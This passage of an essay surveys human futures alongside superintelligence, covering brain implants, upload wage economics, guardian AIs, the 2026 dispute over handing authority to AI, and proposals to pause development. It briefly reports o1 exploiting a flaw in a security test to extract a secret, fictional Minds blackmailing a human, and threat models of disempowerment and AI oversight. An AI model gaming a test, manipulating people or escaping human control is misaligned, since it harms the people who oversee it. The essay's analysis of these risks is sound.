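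All of these devices restore a lost ability, and their success is weak evidence that implants could improve a normal one. A device that produces 60 words a minute would transform the life of someone who can't speak, but it would slow down a healthy speaker. Restoration can also justify risks that enhancement can't, since few people would accept brain surgery to select targets on a screen a little faster than they could with a mouse.

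Companies that want to sell brain-computer interfaces to healthy people are trying to avoid open brain surgery. The simplest approach is to record from outside the head. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes a system that learned from nine volunteers, each of whom typed for ten hours while a scanner measured the magnetic fields of their brains. It recovered 61% of the words, and 78% for the best participant, compared with 8% for earlier methods without surgery. This is still much less accurate than the keyboard the volunteers were using. Meta wants to help people whose brain injuries prevent them from communicating, and the system's accuracy might be different for them.

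Conduit, a start-up, wants to turn thoughts into text with a headband. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to work there in July 2026. She predicts that by 2027 she will be able to read over an AI agent's work and have it respond to her reactions without her typing or speaking. She expects the company to be working on sending signals into the brain by 2030, and AI to feel like "a sixth sense and another limb" by 2035. She calls these scenarios optimistic but highly plausible.

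The evidence so far supports steady progress more than it supports her dates. Meta and Conduit both find that each tenfold increase in data improves results by about the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 hours of recordings raised accuracy by ten points, gaining another ten would require a total of 10,000 hours. Conduit can collect far more data than a university laboratory, and language models can fill gaps by guessing from context. But neither company's method yet sends anything into the brain, which a two-way link would need.

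Kurzweil joined another start-up, Subsense, as an adviser in September. The company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, which would travel from the nose to the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read and stimulate neurons. At the launch, Kurzweil said he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain. Subsense has raised $27 million but is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil's forecast of a link to the cloud in the 2030s leaves little time to develop a device that is still at this stage.

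Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $252 million and backing from Sam Altman and OpenAI, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want. This is a sensible case for a better command interface, but it is much more modest than Altman's 2017 claim that merging was probably humanity's best hope.

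### Torres's criticism

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the whole project in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), arguing mainly that merging would end humanity instead of saving it, because people who became software would be a new species. Torres relies partly on a 2016 interview in which Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. The 2017 essay doesn't mention uploading. The objection is therefore serious for uploading, and perhaps for Kurzweil's hybrids, but it doesn't apply to Arbaugh, who is as human as he was before his operation.

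Torres also warns that people are already becoming dependent on AI. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. The show of hands doesn't measure how many students had done so, since many may have been thinking of the same few classmates. Torres argues that if people stop practising a skill because a machine does it for them, losing the machine would be like suffering reversible brain damage.

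Advocates answer that they want to make people more capable. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Kurzweil says the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are". The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines. Bashkansky gives the most specific reply, that AI connected to people's thoughts would keep them involved in its work.

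One of Jiang's scenarios shows how small that involvement could become. While making coffee in 2027, she briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate. The software passes this on to an AI agent, which infers that she might want an updated chart and starts preparing it. She is pleased with the chart, though she never asked for it. Jiang would have the user confirm a decoded thought before it counts as something she has said. This would keep the system from acting on passing thoughts, but it would also bring back much of the delay that the headband was supposed to remove.

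Torres also asks who would own the computers and who would be allowed to merge, and expects the technology's billionaire backers to keep it for themselves. Trials choose participants for medical reasons, so the first users have been disabled volunteers, including Arbaugh, whose family was not well off. A consumer product would go to people who could pay, and Kurzweil expects those who don't upgrade to lose their influence before long. OpenAI has promised an interface for "anyone" without explaining how everyone would get one.

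Who owns a brain-computer interface would matter even to people who could afford one. Zheng and Meister recount that the main companies making retinal implants went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone who kept part of her memory on a company's servers would have much more to lose if that company failed.

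## Living unaltered beside more capable machines

People who refuse brain implants, or can't afford them, would have to live unaltered beside superintelligent machines. Writers have imagined three ways this could work. Humans could keep their property and live under the same law as the machines, a benevolent superintelligence could look after them, or humans could have their own territory. In each case, people would need resources to live on that the machines had a reason not to take.

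### What people would live on

Most people live by selling their labour. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) explains why they might no longer be able to. The paper is about uploads, but its argument applies to any worker that an employer can copy.

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has uploaded. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and could borrow the money for its own hardware. She has a reason to keep making copies as long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest income she would accept for a copy, but each new copy pushes wages down. Wages end up near the lowest that any capable upload will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers are then copies of that upload. This can happen even if only a few uploads are willing to copy themselves on these terms,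 as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high.

Hanson expects wages to fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs an upload, in a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016) that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. This could take a while. If a first emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, as the LessWrong memo estimated, the price would have to fall a thousandfold, to $40 an hour, before uploads could undercut many human professionals. Other AI is already cheap to copy, so it could have the same effect on wages much sooner in any job it can do from start to finish.

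Human wages might well rise at first. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models two opposing effects. Machines make human work more valuable when they get better at jobs that complement it, and less valuable when they take over the work itself. In the model, the first effect is stronger while computers do only a few jobs, but the second can become stronger once they do most of them. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

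A common reply is that trade benefits both sides even if one is better at everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay on the institute's website.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
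| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for the same food if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, yet both countries save time by trading. Suppose that Freedonia is a machine and Sylvania is a human family that needs 30 of each a week and can work at most 40 hours. Trade cuts the family's work from 50 hours to 45, but it still can't feed itself. Driving a harder bargain wouldn't help enough. Freedonia could make 2¼ buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, so it will never give more than that for one, and even at that rate the family would have to work for more than 43 hours. The law of comparative advantage guarantees that trading is at least as good as not trading, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on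 the proceeds.

The family may have managed before the machine arrived because it rented better land, on which the same food took only 35 hours. But a machine that gets more out of the land can outbid the family for the lease. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about horses, which were sent to glue factories after cars arrived because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. If the family owned the land, it could lease it to the machine and live on the rent.

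Hanson therefore expects unaltered people to live on capital. Copying should make the world as a whole much richer, so people who own shares and property could stop working and still grow wealthier. According to another Econlib post, he and Caplan agreed that humans would keep consuming well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running. Hanson advised his readers to spread their investments and look for ways to sell part of their future wages, though this would work only if buyers didn't expect those wages to collapse.

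The rest of his advice suits people who already have savings. Suppose wages disappear and a household spends $50,000 at the start of each year, while its remaining savings double by the end of the year.

| Savings when wages end | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |

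Even in this extraordinary boom, a household that starts with $60,000 would run out of money in its second year. If investments grew by 10% a year instead, a household would need $550,000 to avoid running out. Most of the world's people have far less than that, so they would depend on other people choosing to share.

Hanson suggests that governments tax uploads and their copies and compensate those who lose out, which he thinks is better than banning uploads. He admits that politicians have often missed deals that could have benefited everyone. He points out that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Uploads might resent it, and they would soon outnumber the people receiving the money.

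### Whether machines would respect property

Capital supports its owners only while others respect their claim to it. Hanson suggests that short people don't rise up and kill all the tall ones partly because they have tall friends, and partly because blond people might be next and nobody knows where it would end. He thinks the same reasons could protect humans, provided that uploads live among them and share their institutions. He considers it unwise to treat uploads as property or tax them especially heavily, and says the same about any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

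Chalmers objected that machines would be too powerful to need human cooperation. The comparison with short people is also weak because it relies on nobody being sure who would be next. Before the American Civil War, courts in the slave states enforced contracts between white citizens for generations while denying enslaved people the right to own anything. Slaveholders did not think this put their own property at risk, because they would never belong to the group the law excluded. Machines could exclude beings with living brains in a similar way.

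That line would be harder to draw in a mixed world. If some people had uploaded, others had half-artificial brains and many had relatives of both kinds, a rule that took property from the slowest minds would worry many slightly faster ones. Hanson's argument is therefore fairly good for the world of uploads he was writing about, but much weaker for a world with only unaltered humans and machines that were never human.

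*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that people should aim for more than a shared law. Its example is a person who gains from trading with the world economy but would obviously gain more if the economy's main goal were to please her. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that enforcing contracts is safer and more workable than proving that a machine's values are benign. But contracts help only while someone is strong enough to enforce them.

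People might be left with very little even if machines break no laws and never seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the leverage that makes their votes and purchases count. The process also reinforces itself, since companies that earn more from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI.

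Suppose a town's residents pay 80% of its taxes. A data centre opens, local jobs disappear, and ten years later the data centre's owner pays 98%. The residents want to swim in the river, and the owner wants to use it for cooling. The council can side with the residents, but if the owner moves the data centre elsewhere, the town can't pay for its schools. The residents will probably lose the river, even though they still have every right they had before.

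Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a fund for the whole population. This suggests that people could protect themselves by settling the rules while governments still need their citizens. Wealthy democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little. But pensioners have children who work, and workers support pensions because they expect to grow old, a reason that would not apply to machines.

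### Whether sparing humans would be cheap

If law can't protect people, perhaps the machines would leave them alone because Earth is such a small part of the Solar System. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is

(6,400 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost nothing. Human bodies need even less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

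Yudkowsky's essay replies that machines wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because they could easily spare it. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has a fortune of $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, applied to that fortune, comes to about $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Humans couldn't rely on buying the sunlight either. Arnault might pay $77 for a biscuit he badly wanted, but not if someone else sold the same biscuit for less. Similarly, humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the machines value than the machines could produce with it themselves.

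Yudkowsky also doesn't expect machines to be satisfied with a modest amount of energy, because companies train AI to be persistent so that it can solve hard problems. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup and restarted the program with a command that printed the secret it was looking for. He adds that even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to save effort.

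The test shows persistence at a task, not an unlimited demand for resources. A persistent accountant still stops when the books balance. But some goals can never be completed, because a machine could always use more energy to prove more theorems or make more copies. A single machine with such a goal could be enough to close the gap.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good one to the people he aimed it at, who argue only that sparing Earth would take few resources, but it leaves open how much goodwill would be enough. A machine that gave human survival one part in two billion of its concern might be willing to leave the gap, and a machine trained largely on human writing could easily end up caring that much. Similarly, people with only a mild interest in wildlife support national parks. Unfortunately, a mildly concerned machine might also settle for something that needs far fewer resources than Earth,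 such as keeping a few thousand people in the kind of zoo Tegmark imagined.

At first, a superintelligence would also have to give up more to spare humans. Earth is a tiny share of the Solar System, but it holds all the mines and factories that the first superintelligence could use. If its machines ran on nuclear power and their consumption doubled every year from 20 terawatts, roughly what humanity uses now, their heat after six years would equal about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by around 2°C. To avoid this, the superintelligence would have to grow more slowly or move its industry into space early, and either would mean giving up far more than half a billionth of its income.

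Vinge suggested that humans could serve as a backup, which would give machines a selfish reason to keep them. He also suggested that machines may always lack some strengths of living things, and so might continue to depend on them, as animals depend on other forms of life. This dependence would protect people well while it lasted, because the machines would be harmed at once if humans disappeared. But machines that could build and repair everything they needed would no longer depend on people.

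The backup argument would still apply to such machines, but it would protect very few people. A few thousand would be enough to restart a human population, and frozen embryos might work instead. A superintelligence could also leave a dormant copy of itself inside a distant asteroid. That copy would be a better backup than humans because it would not need thousands of years to reinvent computers.

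### Separate territory

A reserve would give unaltered people a place where they didn't have to compete. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec proposed keeping Earth for those who remained human and supporting them with taxes on fully automated companies. Anyone who wanted to change radically would have to leave for space.

People inside a reserve could live by working for one another, provided that they owned the land and kept out goods made by the machines. The machines would not push down wages, because a human baker would compete only with other human bakers. But residents would have to go without whatever the machines did better, including medicine. A mother whose son had a disease that the machines could cure would have a strong reason to smuggle in the drug, and if the reserve allowed medicine, other residents would ask for further exceptions, such as tractors.

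Unaltered people might become isolated even if no border separated them from enhanced people. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil calls people who still think mainly with living brain cells "mostly original substrate humans". He imagines that in 2099, people without implants can't meaningfully take part in conversations with those who have them. They could live next door to enhanced people and still know nothing about how their city was run.

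Judging by past cases, reserves last as long as nobody powerful wants what is in them. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. By contrast, the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean still live with almost no outside contact, because India keeps visitors away and has little use for the island. Earth is full of metal and water, so a human reserve here would be in a position closer to that of the Black Hills until the machines had better supplies elsewhere.

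Separation also weakens the protection Hanson hoped for. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups that mix, and warned against banishing uploads to space or the sea. A reserve gives each side fewer friends and trading partners on the other. He was probably right about groups of similar strength, but when one side is far weaker, mixing has its own dangers, and a reserve at least makes it obvious when the stronger side has broken its promise.

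### A benevolent guardian

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began to appear in 1987, describe in detail how humans might live under kind machines. Superintelligent Minds run the spaceships and the vast artificial worlds on which most people live. Nobody needs money or a job, and people who dislike the arrangement can leave. Banks's humans are somewhat altered, since they have glands that produce drugs and live for centuries, but they are far less capable than the Minds and don't try to match them.

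This society is stable because the Minds like people, and nothing else would restrain them if their attitude changed. Banks also shows that the machines are not always candid. In *The Player of Games* (1988), they manoeuvre a champion game-player into helping bring down an empire, partly by blackmailing him, and he learns their purpose only afterwards. They treat him well and he enjoys much of it, but he never really had a choice.

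A guardian's values would have to last. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that it would stop caring about humans, the arrangement would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. A superintelligence might do much better by checking copies of itself against one another, but these checks would also make a mistake in its original values very hard to correct.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard a benevolent guardian as one of the better outcomes. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction than give it instructions, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they intended. Teslo calls this view "handoverism" and doubts that anyone could determine that the AI was benevolent. She also asks what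 democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

Alexander's condition answers the first doubt only in theory, because he assumes people have already checked the AI successfully. Consent is a harder question. People could vote for a guardian, but if they could later dismiss it, it would not really be in charge. If they couldn't, one generation would have decided for all later ones. A guardian that wanted to step down whenever most people wanted it to would avoid this dilemma, though people would still have to trust that its desire was genuine.

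### What would be left to do

Even machines that protected people perfectly might leave them with nothing useful to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid work, from deep redundancy, in which much of leisure also becomes pointless. People who had lost their jobs could still exercise, study and bring up children. But if a drug gave the benefits of exercise, a device could write knowledge into the brain, and a robot were a better parent, they would have no practical reason to do those things themselves.

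Bostrom offers several defences against emptiness. Pleasure would survive, because it doesn't require anyone to be useful. So would the quality of experience, such as the enjoyment of beauty or understanding. People could also do things for their own sake, or adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball with a club instead of carrying it to the hole. Other people and traditions could also give them purposes that no machine could fulfil. If a man wants a scarf that his sister has knitted, a better scarf from a machine won't do, and a family that honours its ancestors has to do the remembering itself.

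Purposes that depend on a result fare much worse, as the botanist's did. A surgeon could not even carry on for enjoyment, because it would be wrong to insist on operating herself once a machine could do it more safely.

Unaltered people would have one advantage in the world Bostrom describes, because they would still have reasons to make an effort. Someone who refuses a drug that would make her fit and a device that would teach her chemistry still has to run and study. If she has good reasons for refusing, that effort has a real purpose, though critics could call it artificial because she could stop refusing at any time. A vegetarian likewise has a good reason to learn to cook lentils, even though she could give up her principles and eat meat.

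In Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind, the AI that runs his world, whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It could, but it compares him to people who struggle up a mountain and still value the climb after finding that others have flown to the top for a picnic. This answer is convincing for a composer who mainly loves composing, but less so for one who cares most about the result.

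### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed, at least in public, about how much authority to hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer.

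Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps using values derived from people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

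Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that efficiency could not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes AI that governs society but often welcomes AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still slow or stop some of those tasks, including the development of new AI without adequate human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

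Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, complained that rival executives repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to a follow-up article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

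All three men say they oppose letting AI govern, yet they sell systems that take over more and more work. They differ mainly in how openly they discuss the decisions they would delegate. Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to many of those decisions. Matching a donated kidney to a patient is a task, but an AI that matches every kidney in the country and learns from experience how to weigh a patient's age against time spent waiting is making health policy. People still govern if they set the weights, understand the results and can take the job back. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people could gradually lose all of this by handing over tasks that each seem sensible to delegate.

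Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports an AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety favour a handover. Teslo based that estimate on her impressions rather than a survey, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay.

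Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people in the AI industry share an intuition that control by AI is inevitable, but not a belief that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his listeners to reject that intuition. Such resignation can help bring about the outcome people fear, because those who think it is certain have little reason to design anything else.

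Mowshowitz describes an alternative proposed by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a limit on how fast AI advances, and Barak doesn't know how to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have rejected a handover without finding a better plan, and that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

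## Refusing, limiting or delaying superintelligence

Many lists of options omit the option of not building superintelligence because they assume that someone has already built it. Chalmers asks what place humans would have beside machines more intelligent than they are, and Pearce compares three futures in which AI keeps improving. Omitting refusal isn't an argument against it, but Vinge did offer one, and people who consider refusal hopeless still rely on a similar argument.

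### Vinge's argument that a ban would fail

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so tempting that somebody will pursue it whatever laws or customs forbid it.
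3. A ban therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Even if the first two steps are true, a ban that changes who builds superintelligence may also delay it. If the leading country is a year ahead and stops, superintelligence could arrive up to a year later.

The argument also conflicts with Vinge's belief that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the country that builds it may gain nothing. The next table uses illustrative values to show what a country gains from each choice. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a machine that escapes everyone's control, which happens with probability p.

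| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 2 | 0 |
| Build | 3 × (1 − p) | 1 × (1 − p) |

If p is zero, building is better whatever the rival does, as Vinge assumed. If p is 50%, building alone is worth only 1.5, so a country that trusts its rival to hold off should hold off too. But if the rival builds, building too is still worth 0.5, while holding off is worth nothing. A treaty could therefore last if both countries took the danger seriously and could check on each other, but a government that put p at 10% would still want to cheat.

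Vinge could reply that the advantage comes in small steps. A slightly better AI helps its users win contracts and battles, and nobody knows which improvement will be the dangerous one. Countries would have to stop while the next step still looked safe and profitable, which is much harder than refusing an obvious catastrophe.

### Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) for stopping the development of dangerous technologies in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom. He thought they could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and small groups could make them using knowledge alone.

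Joy reached his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against, since an artificial immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere. Becoming robots, as Kurzweil hoped to, would probably mean losing our humanity. Joy wrote, "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", meaning limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

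Joy is one of the few writers who give reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but his list of them is incomplete. He doesn't consider developing the same technologies slowly, with tests at each stage. He rejects shields partly because nobody could build them in time, but a worldwide inspection system might not be ready in time either.

Joy admitted that inspection would be difficult. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and military work on the bomb could stay in national laboratories. But companies would develop the newer technologies for profit, so inspectors would need unprecedented access to private firms and computer networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

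In one respect, AI has turned out to be easier to monitor than Joy feared. To train the most capable models, companies need not just knowledge but also tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make, and enough electricity for a town. Inspectors can count chips and look for large data centres, but this will work only as long as dangerous AI needs so much equipment.

### Where restraint has held

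Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. President Nixon ended the programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and an international convention banned such weapons in 1972. Joy explains that the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily. Similarly, an AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but a thief needs only to copy a file.

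The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The convention did not provide for inspections, so other countries could only suspect what was happening. Vinge's argument predicts this kind of cheating. But the Soviet Union gained little from it, because germs are hard to aim and its enemies had nuclear weapons. A country that secretly built an obedient superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

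Bans on human cloning have lasted better. Many countries prohibited it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody has since shown that a cloned person exists. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys by a method similar to the one used for Dolly, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason the bans have held. Few people want a clone, infertile couples have other treatments, and cloning would make no country richer or stronger. This case shows that a ban can last for decades when hardly anyone has a reason to break it.

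Heritable gene editing is a more useful precedent for restraint. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed with it without evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. Three years later He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later tightened its criminal law. A single scientist was able to break the norm, but no race to produce edited babies followed. One reason may be that a country would have to wait twenty years for any benefit from edited children, while a company can sell a better AI model within weeks. Start-ups are now working towards safer embryo editing, so this restraint may weaken as the techniques improve.

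Nuclear weapons resemble AI more closely, because governments expect a large military advantage from both and both require scarce materials. In June 1946 the United States submitted the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international agency. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Later agreements did more to slow the spread of the weapons, and only nine countries have them today, though many more could build them. But AI would be harder to check than nuclear power. Governments can inspect a power station to make sure it isn't supplying a bomb programme, but a medical AI and a superintelligence could use the same chips and much of the same research.

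These cases show that Vinge was wrong if he meant that bans achieve nothing. But none of them involved all the leading powers giving up something that each expected to make it much richer and stronger.

### Proposals to halt or postpone

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no broader group had ever signed an open letter about AI safety.

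The statement doesn't explain who would judge whether the conditions had been met or how the ban would be enforced. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* interprets it as forbidding actions that have a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The vagueness probably helped such different people to sign. But the ban wouldn't stop Vinge's small steps, because any company can say that its next model won't be superintelligent.

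In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that one built with present methods would kill everyone. They want an international treaty that stops the race to build superintelligence in every country, including their own. Advanced chips would have to stay where inspectors can monitor them, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Governments would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more efficient. If a country built an illegal data centre and diplomacy failed, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it.

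A limit on chips would soon fail without the limit on research. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a system that needs 24,300 chips today would need only 100 after five years.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the ban to solve the problem by itself. They suggest enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could work out how to make superintelligence safe. Their halt would therefore have to last until enhanced children had grown up. People who think ordinary researchers could solve the problem sooner have much less reason to want such a long halt.

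In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. The group agrees with Vinge that people can't put off superintelligence forever, but it doesn't think this makes delay pointless.

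Americans seem to favour caution. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Daily Beast reports that only 5% supported unregulated development. The survey doesn't show how many would still want to wait if waiting meant slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. But it suggests that the statement's second condition, strong public support, is far from met in the United States.

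### What the companies proposed in November 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits are meant to keep people in control while AI development continues. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the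 models do. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The measure is simple, but it can't directly show how far a model exceeds human ability, because language models have predicted text better than people for years without being better at everything else. Constantin notes that the proposal also doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Reckless companies would have no reason to adopt the proposal, although a cautious one could do so today.

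Anthropic announced its own delay the same day, postponing pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

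Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median change of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

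*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table gives estimates for applying each wait to every new model. The first two columns of figures come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). All the estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

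| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
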